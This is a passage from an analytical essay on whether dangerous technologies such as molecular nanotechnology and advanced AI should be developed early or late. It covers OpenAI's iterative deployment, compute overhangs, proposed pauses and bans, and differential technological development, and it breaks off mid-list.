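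That finding is some of the best support for iterative deployment, because a debate before release might well have focused on the wrong dangers. But OpenAI's own staff learned the most from the release, since they could see how customers used the system. The public learns from deployment only what it notices for itself or what the company publishes.

By 2025 OpenAI saw its early caution as the result of a mistaken theory. It explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. If progress is discontinuous, people can learn little from present systems about the later ones that matter, and developers can only practise by treating weak models with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expects a continuous series of ever more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It therefore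 holds that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the 2025 statement but complained that the company was rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. OpenAI had released a weaker version, watched what happened and then released a stronger one. If he is right, a company can follow this method by holding back its strongest version until people have had time with a weaker one, rather than releasing first and looking for problems afterwards. This would give society more time.

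The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the theory itself in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that a company that refuses to respond "too early" to exponential progress, and waits until it can observe the effects, will inevitably respond too late. Safety measures that worked on one model may also fail on the next.

Altman still supports iterative deployment but has dropped most of the doubts about it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credits it with leading OpenAI to this approach, which Altman describes as one of the most important things the company has figured out. He writes that society has to contend with each level of capability and that this "requires time", but he does not say how much. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it goes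 further.

Iterative deployment can inform the public only about systems that are released to the public. OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety says the company may respond to unacceptable risks by restricting a model to trusted users, or by releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that ordinary people would have the least experience of the most dangerous systems. Even releasing a system may not be enough to inform the public about it. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* said that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and that the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it was "immense".

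### How this differs from Drexler's argument

In Drexler's argument of 1990, serious debate starts when serious development starts. In OpenAI's version, people begin to engage with the technology when they can use it. The difference can be many years. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by Drexler's premise the public should have been debating its project for seven years by then. By OpenAI's own reasoning, most of that time taught the public little. (How people reacted to ChatGPT is evidence on which account is closer to the truth.)

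Starting early on AI therefore does not guarantee an early debate about it. A developer could work slowly in private for ten years and release its first product shortly before progress sped up. Debate would then begin with that release, and the time left before powerful AI arrived would depend on when the company released it and how quickly its later systems improved.

Altman's position also differs from Drexler's, because Altman leads a company that raises money, sells products and competes to build AGI, while Drexler wrote books and ran no assembler project. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil declaring that it cared deeply about climate change and promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might welcome the statement but still be wary because it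 came from an oil company.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, took the argument about short timelines seriously but suspected that Altman had found a justification for what he wanted to do anyway. The commenter added that short timelines help coordination only if developers try to coordinate, and thought that releasing ChatGPT had instead intensified the race between companies.

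A self-interested argument can still be correct. But the developer decides when to start, what to release and how much to tell the public, so outsiders have good reason to check whether it still follows the argument when doing so goes against its interests. Soon afterward, buying chips provided a test of this.

### Building more chips

In February 2024, a year after Altman's post, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with a preference for building AGI while compute was scarce. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise anything like the full sum, but thought that any large increase in chip supply would both shorten timelines and speed up the takeoff. The original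 argument was that less time before AGI was worth accepting in return for more time after it, but adding chips could reduce both.

Altman did not address this when he publicly answered critics of the plan. In Daniel (2024), *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, he contrasts people who "grind to help secure our collective future" with those who write Substacks about why the effort will fail. Lovely more usefully asked Altman to explain whether he had changed his mind about overhangs.

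OpenAI later made computing central to its strategy. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, its first custom chip, which Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) took as evidence of Altman's long-term plan. Friar, writing for the company in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reported that the chip could do more work per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs finished models rather than training new ones. If someone built an AGI, such chips would be well suited to running many copies of it.

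In his 2026 principles, Altman admits that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and says that OpenAI does it out of a belief in universal prosperity. He writes that sharing the benefits of AI widely requires a great deal of infrastructure at much lower cost. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets this as a justification for the company's business decisions. Sharing the benefits widely is a serious reason for wanting cheap computing, but it does not explain why an overhang is no longer a danger, and the 2026 principles do not mention overhangs.

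A better defence would distinguish a narrower sense of "overhang", meaning capacity that nobody is using. Chips don't add to this overhang if a company uses them as soon as it installs them, and developers who train a slightly larger model with each new batch of chips can find problems as they go. An industry that builds and uses chips steadily might therefore avoid the sudden jump that Altman feared in 2023.

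This defence works for training but poorly for takeoff, because owners can reassign chips. A data centre used to answer customers' questions one week could run thousands of automated researchers the next, if a new model made that worthwhile. Sandberg's overshoot counts all the computing a budget can buy on the day the technology works, whether or not it was already in use, so by that measure a vast expansion makes the change more abrupt.

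Altman may also think the question of timing is largely settled. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes him saying in 2025 that "the takeoff has started". If it has, OpenAI has its short timeline and only the speed of the takeoff is still open. That makes the supply of computing more important to the original argument.

### Would a pause create an overhang?

Others used the idea of an overhang against a pause in AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, explains the worry with a longer ban. If governments stopped progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely, chips would have improved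 in the meantime. Developers could suddenly train much larger systems, and capabilities might race back up to their previous trend. (Heninger looked for examples of this in the history of other technologies and found none.)

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, quantified the danger. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought from graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would improve 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Belrose thought governments were unlikely to pause hardware research as well, because the chips have many other uses. Lifting the pause in stages would help, but developers would still get better hardware faster than they would have without a pause.

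The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, hardware improves by about 15% in six months, which is hardly an overhang. A ten-year pause would allow a 16-fold hardware gain, but that equals only about two years of normal growth in the compute used to train AI models. Lovely reports that this compute grew about a hundred-millionfold between 2010 and early 2024, which means it doubled roughly every six months. Most of that growth came from developers spending more. Money and better algorithms could also accumulate during a pause and make the jump afterward larger.

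AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, also from September 2023, identifies what the two sides need to settle. In one simple model, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer who pauses catches up with it afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a five-year pause delays everything by five years. The truth is somewhere between the two and depends on how much of the progress comes from raw computing. One way to judge this is to ask how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute matters most and a paused developer could catch up quickly. If it would have been far weaker, the developer would still need time to acquire the missing know-how.

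*Against argument from overhang risk* takes the shortage of chips as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a jump sharp enough to remove nearly every obstacle to superintelligence. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if chipmakers brought out three new generations during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing at the end. At Belrose's rate, it would buy only 2.3 times as much. The commenter's figure looks too high because it assumes a new generation every year, while the two graphics cards used for the fourfold estimate came out two years apart.

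By 2023 the public had already begun to use and argue about AI, so debate could have continued during a pause in development. Such a pause would therefore have differed from the late start that Drexler warned about. In the catch-up model, AGI comes no earlier than it would have without the pause, and in the other model it comes later by the full length of the pause. In both models, the public has at least as long to debate it.

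A pause can take away the series of intermediate systems that people would otherwise have seen one at a time. Belrose thought this a serious loss because researchers need real systems to test their ideas on. According to Belrose, people working on AI safety had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and their theories were very little help in working out how to make powerful AI safe. Supporters of a pause would have to show that researchers, lawmakers and the public could make better use of the time with the systems they already had.

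## The case for starting later

Supporters of a later start think a society can prepare for a technology nobody is building yet, so they care more about the total time until it arrives than about the length of the debate. They also doubt that a society with poor tools could make good use of a long debate. Some want the public to decide whether development should happen at all before it goes any further.

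### Preparing without a project

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that more total time before powerful AI could be worth having, even if huge efforts delayed it by only a couple of years. An extra year contains eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of them has to be spent on something useful. Safety research continues during a delay, and relations between rival countries may improve. Public opinion can also change quickly when new evidence is arriving fast, as it did about Covid-19 in February 2020, so a one-year delay might win support for a longer one.

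Whether the extra years make up for a shorter debate depends on two quantities. Suppose that a year of development and debate is worth one unit of preparation, and a year before development starts is worth *p*. If waiting a year saves *k* years of work, society gains *p* units by waiting and loses *k*. It is better prepared after a later start if

*p* > *k*

In the model with invented numbers, *k* is about 0.98 in year 0, so waiting would be justified only if a year without debate were worth almost as much as a year with it. By year 30, *k* has fallen to 0.5. If tools improve by only 1.9% a year, *k* averages less than 0.4 over the first twenty years, and even fairly poor preparation would justify waiting. The objection is therefore weaker the more slowly early work goes compared with late work.

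Drexler's side can reply that *p* is close to zero, because few people debate or prepare for something that nobody is building. The best evidence comes from Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022). Snodin, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had devoted between zero and half of one full-time researcher to the subject over the previous five years or so. He put the Foresight Institute's figure at perhaps 0.2 to 0.6 full-time researchers. He also had the impression that most scientists in the relevant fields had never heard of atomically precise manufacturing. So for some thirty years after Drexler's argument, the world had roughly the late start he warned against, and hardly anyone used the time to prepare.

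This supports Drexler less than it seems to. Snodin also guessed that $10–100 million a year was already going into work fairly well directed at the technology, so some funded development had not led to serious debate either. General preparation, such as better medicine and computer security, continued over those thirty years for unrelated reasons. *p* may be close to zero for specialised planning but well above zero for everything else.

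Calendar time also matters more for some kinds of preparation than for others. Snodin distinguishes work that people can do in parallel from work in which each step has to wait for the last. If planners can do everything in parallel, a government could hire a hundred of them once the technology looks near, and the earlier years would add little. But if they have to develop basic concepts, train people and then build on the results, hiring more people later can't make up for the lost years. Snodin was very uncertain but thought the work was probably at least somewhat sequential. That is a reason to begin planning early, which is much cheaper than beginning development early and doesn't bring the technology nearer in the same way.

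### What a society with weaker tools can do

Weak computers and crude instruments slow development. Critics sometimes reverse Drexler's second premise and say that a weaker technology base shortens the period for reflection, but they are wrong if they mean that poor tools speed up development.

The objection is much stronger if it is about how much *useful* reflection people can do. The tools that help developers often help everyone else. Snodin lists AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, among the technologies that support progress towards advanced nanotechnology. Better models of molecules would also help a critic work out whether a proposed machine could function, or help a government design a defence against it. In 1990 the public would have had more time to think about assemblers but much less ability to find out what these machines could do.

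To see roughly how much this matters, suppose again, as in the earlier model, that the speed of development doubles every five years. A project starting in year 0 then takes 30 years, and one starting in year 20 takes 11.5. The table shows the total reflection during each project, measured in years of thinking with the tools available in year 0.

| How fast the tools for reflection improve | Start in year 0 | Start in year 20 |
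|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 | 11.5 |
| Doubling every 10 years | 101 | 71 |
| Doubling every 5 years | 454 | 454 |
| Doubling every 2½ years | 14,770 | 21,590 |

If reflection improves exactly as fast as development, both projects allow the same amount of reflection, because each lasts until developers have done a fixed amount of work and the thinkers keep pace with them. Drexler's extra years therefore help only if reflection improves more slowly than development. This seems likely for moral argument and lawmaking, which have not doubled in speed every five years, and less likely for forecasting or detection, which depend more on computers. The table leaves out any reflection before a project begins, and including it would favour the later start.

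In *Engines of Creation*, including the afterwords of 1985 and 1996, Drexler had high hopes for better tools of argument, and for two inventions in particular. A fact forum would be a formal hearing on a technical question, in which opposing experts state their claims, question each other and establish what they agree on, leaving the choice of policy to others. Hypertext publishing would link documents so that anyone reading a claim could also find the published criticisms of it, which would make bad arguments harder to spread.

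If Drexler was right about these inventions, a debate held after they arrived would be better than one held before. The World Wide Web came into wide use soon after his 1990 argument and provided part of what he wanted. But its links run only one way, so a reader cannot see from a page who has criticised it. Fact forums never became a normal part of lawmaking. Few people would now say the internet has simply made public debate wiser. Anyone who recommends waiting for better ways to argue has to allow for the chance that they will not come, or that they will come with new ways to mislead people.

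Drexler could also have reasonably replied that a society that starts early can adopt better tools as they appear, provided that development lasts long enough. In the model, the early project finishes only eighteen months before the late one, so both publics finish their debates with nearly the same tools. The early public first spends longer debating with bad tools, but this does harm only if early mistakes last, for example because people take sides on poor evidence and then will not change their minds.

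In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) cite the philosopher Rebecca Roache's point that analysis is especially valuable while a field is young, before institutions and careers depend on it and make it hard to restrict. But early analysis is also more ambiguous, because nobody yet knows important details of the technology. This tension is known as the Collingridge dilemma. They conclude that early information is especially valuable when people can get it. This supports studying a technology early, which takes far less money than building it.

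### Snodin's reasons for not speeding up

Snodin wanted more people to think about advanced nanotechnology, a slightly broader category than Drexler's molecular manufacturing, but did not want anyone to hurry its development. He gave three reasons:

- The effects could be dramatic, and they could be very good or very bad.
- Faster progress may be hard to reverse, because visible advances attract more researchers and money, which keep up the pace.
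- Society can wait, and may learn more about the effects in the meantime.

The uncertainty in his first reason is real. Umbrello and Baum went through the likely effects sector by sector and expected benefits for material wealth, the environment, space travel and nuclear disarmament, and harm from violent groups and faster progress in AI. They thought the net effect was probably positive, but they could not quantify any part of it and drew no definite conclusion. They also point out that precaution could justify either discouraging the research until someone has shown that it cannot cause a catastrophe, or encouraging it because cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might prevent a different catastrophe. Starting later would delay those benefits.

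Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour delay, so the case for starting later rests mostly on the other two reasons. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. Building it now is worth 0 on average. If waiting would reveal which it is, society could build it only in the good case, and waiting would be worth 50 on average, minus the losses from delay. This gain requires that people learn something while they wait and can refuse the technology if the news is bad.

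Drexler would have doubted both. He thought somebody would build assemblers in any case, perhaps in secret, so refusing was not really an option. As for learning, Snodin's own account is discouraging. He thought much of the public work on nanotechnology strategy was of low quality, and his very rough guess was that the technology had come a tenth of the way in 35 years. Society may be unable to answer some questions, such as whether a molecular machine can run reliably, until someone tries to build one. But it can answer others with less effort. Snodin suggested forecasting the main effects, watching for signs of sudden progress, and asking what people would do if they knew the technology would arrive in 2032.

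Snodin was relaxed about waiting partly because he expected a long and obvious period of development, with many years of warning. Drexler expected much the same, but Snodin drew the opposite conclusion, that most of the preparation could wait until the warning came. He gave advanced nanotechnology a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040, a number he called "very made up and not stable", and a median date of about 2110 if it is possible at all.

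He also listed reasons the warning could be short. The technology might be easier than it looks, or AI might greatly speed up the research. AI has advanced quickly since Snodin wrote, which makes the second possibility more serious. If powerful AI could do decades of molecular engineering in a year or two, a society that had waited for the project to begin would have very little time to debate it. Drexler's premise that early work is slow would then be true in an extreme form, and people could think at their own pace only during those slow early years. Even then, starting early would help only if people used those years to debate, which they have hardly done so far.

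Drexler also thought that development would start the debate, but Snodin feared that debate would start development, since a subject with so little attention could easily get more, and excitement about it would draw in researchers. He thought that emphasising military uses would be particularly harmful. Still, he was unsure whether he would rather learn that the technology was coming sooner or later, and allowed that speeding it up might one day prove right.

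### Grace on slowing down AI

If early debate might encourage development, it matters whether people can also use debate to hold a technology back. In her essay, Grace mainly attacks the assumption that they can't. She uses "slowing down dangerous AI" to mean anything from a general fall in funding, to moving researchers onto safer work, to halting particular kinds of research until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She only tentatively favoured doing this soon, and mainly called for people to think about it properly.

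She argues that restraint in developing technology is common. Scientists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then agreed on rules for them. Many countries discourage human cloning and the genetic modification of people without having explicitly agreed to do so, and a man in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Neglect can also cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. These cases are evidence against the view that someone always builds what can be built. They are weaker evidence about technologies with obvious military value, since neither cloning nor penicillin seemed likely to give one country control over another.

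The usual objection is that if careful developers hold back, careless ones will win. Grace answers it with a simple game. Two sides each choose whether to spend one unit on building powerful AI. A side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose ten units in a catastrophe. On average, one side can expect:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
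|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, each side does best by copying the other when the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%. Racing makes sense if the rival is certain to build, but if both sides can see that the other is holding back, neither has a reason to start. Below 45%, building is worthwhile even if the rival holds back, so the result is an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, neither side should build, whatever the other does.

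Grace says the payoffs are invented, and changing them can change the conclusion. If each side loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. So with a plausible change in the numbers, both sides should avoid a race that each should otherwise join. In a more detailed model, she found a case in which the best policy was to put everything into safety even though the rival put in nothing, because half the benefit of the safety work also reached the rival.

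Grace's answer shows that racing is not automatically rational, but not that rivals will hold back. Whether they do depends on what each believes about the danger and about the other, and secret programmes would make those beliefs less reliable, as Drexler and his co-authors rightly worried. Grace's best reply is that people often exaggerate the alternatives. A delay doesn't have to bind every country forever, and two years of partial restraint can be worth having.

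Critics worry that regulators who do not understand future AI will write bad rules. Grace thinks that clumsy rules are quite good at slowing development, since breaking something takes less understanding than making it work. If so, a society that forecasts poorly could still delay a technology, but it would have more trouble deciding when to end the delay, or telling dangerous research from research that would make the technology safe.

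Grace considers an argument for speed that is close to Drexler's. If the money available for hardware grows by a fixed amount each year, pushing ahead now may force slower progress later. Powerful AI would arrive at the same time, but people would spend more of the wait with systems advanced enough to learn from. She finds this plausible, and also thinks a limited amount of delay may be more useful shortly before powerful AI arrives, but she thinks each argument could support either speed or delay.

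### The Statement on Superintelligence

By 2025 the demand to decide first had become a public campaign. On 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, in a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until two conditions hold:

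1. Researchers have reached "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. The public supports it, which the statement calls "strong public buy-in".

The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. One count on the campaign's site gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

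The institute also published a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support this, because people who reject unregulated development may still want their country to develop superintelligence first. The 64% figure is better evidence, though it comes from an organisation that was campaigning for that answer.

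Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the statement, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. But it would prohibit development for as long as either condition was unmet, which could be forever. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how to measure public support. A later declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions but requires agreement only that superintelligence "can be done" safely, not that it *will* be. This is much easier to satisfy, because a safe method might exist without every developer using it.

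If debate depends on development, as Drexler reasoned, a prohibition might end the debate that is supposed to produce the public support required by the second condition. This is not much of a problem for AI, because the prohibition would apply only to systems well beyond today's. Companies could go on building and selling weaker ones, and the public would still have plenty to argue about. A similar ban on assemblers in 1990 would have left the public with almost nothing to look at. The statement is also not an example of debate that came before serious development, since it came ten years after the founding of OpenAI and its supporters are asking for a decision before the last step of development.

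The first condition is harder to meet without development. Scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is controllable until they have studied systems close to it, and building those systems may already be dangerous. Supporters of the statement could answer that if establishing safety requires taking that risk, nobody should take it. The boundary is also unclear. The statement refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement refers to *most* cognitive tasks, and a company might cross one threshold years before the other.

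In September 2026 the idea reached the US Congress in a stricter form. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Senator Bernie Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules for it. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a lower threshold than the statement's. Under the statement, later debate could end the prohibition by producing scientific agreement and public support, but under the bill people would have to repeal a law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,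 reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

By then, some of the people building AI had asked for a slowdown themselves, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Altman's position had changed less than it might seem, because in his 2023 post he preferred an early AGI but expected the leading projects to slow down at critical moments. President Donald Trump refused, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He was raising the objection that delay lets others take the lead, and he heads the government best placed to test it. On the same day, though,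 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would hold talks on AI, with a first meeting due by November.

Other governments have gone further in their declarations than in their laws. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed this but asked for more, including a requirement that companies obtain licences before development as well as before release. On 9 November the leaders of six countries, including France and Canada, signed a declaration with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration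 on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Such a framework could supply evidence for the statement's first condition, but it lets development continue while scientists collect that evidence.

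## The case that the order of arrival matters more than the date

Delaying a dangerous technology by ten years does little good if nobody builds a defence against it in that time. If the defence is already in place, the technology may do little harm. Some writers therefore care less about when a technology arrives than about what arrives before it. Bostrom named this view "differential technological development".

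### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's future, Bostrom shared Drexler's doubt that rival states could enforce a complete ban on a potentially lucrative technology. A single breach could end humanity if it released a replicator that can survive in the wild. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps which comes first. Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies.

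In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could get the weapons. In biotechnology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it and gains a lead over its potential enemies.

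The idea is much older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also taught defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks bans deserve more consideration than Bostrom gave them. He points out that even without a ban, opponents have kept some technologies from being developed by making the work too costly. A technology's potential profit therefore depends partly on public opinion. If he is right, public debate can slow a technology even when the debate produces no law.

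### Risks of waiting and risks of arrival

Bostrom's preferences about order rest on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which he popularised in his 2014 book. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a *state risk* comes from remaining in a situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new situation, and waiting does not in itself change its size.

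If a state risk has probability *h* each year, the chance of disaster over *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Suppose, for illustration, that natural disasters and existing weapons carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and that a new technology would end this risk but has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. Waiting 20 years adds a risk of about 2%, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the 10% to about 8% or less. Waiting can do that only through what people finish during those 20 years, which is why Bostrom looks at the order of arrival.

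*Superintelligence* holds that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate risks from nature, such as asteroids and natural pandemics, because it could deploy countermeasures. In 2002 Bostrom already wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. He expected superintelligence to speed up work on nanotechnology so much that little time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, and people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. The main exception he saw was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, so someone who wants the first superintelligence to be an enhanced human mind might want nanotechnology first.

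The distinction between state risks and step risks can support haste or delay, depending on how large each risk is. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be good to get superintelligence early. By 2014, according to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI, which gave him less reason to hurry.

The guide also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, so something may usually stop a civilisation before it spreads through space. A rogue AI is a poor explanation, because it would probably spread visibly itself. The obstacle may therefore be a danger that comes before AI, in which case waiting is riskier than Bostrom thinks. Bostrom had considered the same puzzle in 2002 and concluded little from it, because the obstacle might be a step in the distant past, such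 as the origin of life.

The date matters more to anyone who gives special weight to people now alive, because many of them will die during a long wait. Bostrom raised this point in 2002 but left the moral question open. He returned to it in a later working paper on the best timing of superintelligence for existing people. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes the paper as a mathematical case for "cautious acceleration" and a striking change from the precaution of his 2014 book.

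### Three meanings of "slower"

Michael Aird, in *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, asks why anyone would want a technology to arrive in 50 years instead of 5. He finds three separate reasons:

- **Order.** The technology would come after some other development that makes it less dangerous.
- **Gradualness.** It would develop in many small steps instead of a few big jumps.
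- **Distance from now.** People who are already working to reduce the risk would have longer to do it.

A reader of Aird's post suggested examples from biotechnology. Cheap desktop DNA printers should come after good methods of screening what people print. Gradual use of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, would let people observe the effects. The genetic modification of human embryos could wait while societies agree on rules.

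These reasons support different actions. Someone who cares only about order can speed up the defence without changing when the dangerous technology arrives. Aird points out that it doesn't matter to such a person whether that technology is 5 or 50 years away, if the defence is equally likely to come first in either case. Someone who cares about gradualness might instead ask developers to slow down after each breakthrough.

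Drexler wanted people to have a long period in which to watch the technology develop, so his argument is closest to the case for gradualness, as is Eckersley and Sandberg's case for early emulation. Grace's case for delay is mostly about how far in the future the technology arrives. Some apparent disagreements between these writers are therefore about what they want more time for.

Aird thinks developing technologies in a better order is a more targeted form of protection than extra time, but also a more brittle one, because it helps only if people have correctly identified the danger and the development that will reduce it. Extra time helps many kinds of work at once, including work on laws and social norms. Aird does not count these under order because he uses the word only for technologies.

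Aird also describes a case in which speeding up the first steps of a technology could make sense. Suppose nobody could finish the technology without very advanced AI, which would then finish it quickly. Early progress would hardly change the date of arrival, but it would give people something concrete to study and prepare for. Drexler reached a similar conclusion but did not give this reason. Aird expects such cases to be rare, and he warns that acting on this reasoning could make technologies arrive in a worse order or bring this one sooner.

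### A defence due in year 31

In the basic model, the order of arrival can conflict with time for debate. A project that starts in year 0 produces its technology in year 30.0, and one that starts in year 20 does so in year 31.5. A protective technology due in year 31 on its own schedule would arrive after the first project's technology but before the second's.

| | Start in year 0 | Start in year 20 |
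|---|---|---|
| Years of debate | 30 | 11.5 |
| Years without protection | 1 | 0 |

The early start gives the public 18.5 more years to debate but also one year without protection. The longer debate could easily be worth a 1% chance of catastrophe during that year, but it would have to accomplish a great deal to be worth a 30% chance.

The example depends on the defence being ready between the two arrival dates. If it is ready by year 30, neither start leaves a gap. If it is ready in year 40, the early start leaves ten years without protection and the late start leaves eight and a half. Starting 20 years later can never shorten the gap by more than a year and a half. If the defence is equally likely to be ready at any time between years 20 and 50, the choice of starting date has only a 5% chance of deciding whether the technology or the defence arrives first.

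So where tools improve this quickly, people who care about order should work on the defence and worry less about when development starts. The starting date matters far more where tools improve slowly. At 1.9% a year, the same delay postpones arrival by about twelve years, and the chance that the delay decides the order rises to about 40%.

Some defences cannot come first, because they are made with the dangerous technology. Bostrom hoped for "active shields", a kind of artificial immune system built with nanotechnology. Suppose such a shield takes a tenth as much work as the original project, and the same team begins on it as soon as the technology arrives. In the model, the shield is ready about eight months after the technology if the project started early, and just under seven months after it if the project started late. The starting date therefore barely affects the gap. Designing the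 shield in advance could shorten it, and so could Bostrom's plan to have a superintelligence do the work.

The defence also has to be put into use, not just invented. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines that someone discovers an easy way to make nuclear explosions. The period of vulnerability ends only when it becomes reasonably affordable to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If the defence in the earlier example exists by year 31 but takes another five years to install, the early start leaves six years without protection and the late start leaves four and a half, so in both cases the danger arrives before the protection.

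### How nanotechnology, emulation and AI affect one another

In the example, the defence and the dangerous technology develop separately. In reality, progress on one technology often speeds up progress on others, so starting early on one can make the dangers of another arrive sooner.

Snodin thinks it very plausible that advanced nanotechnology would provide cheaper and more powerful computers, and that these would bring forward *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He tentatively guesses that this would happen before nanotechnology's other large effects, such as new weapons. If a society started developing assemblers early to allow a long debate about them, the first great danger might then come from AI. The debate would still be useful if it covered AI, but people arguing about grey goo and factory jobs might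 easily miss the connection between nanotechnology and AI.

The influence also runs the other way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that could come with a rapid, AI-driven burst of progress. Snodin's rough probabilities suggest that this order is the likelier one. He gave advanced nanotechnology a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. For the case in which AI does come first, he multiplied three guesses:

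- a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040
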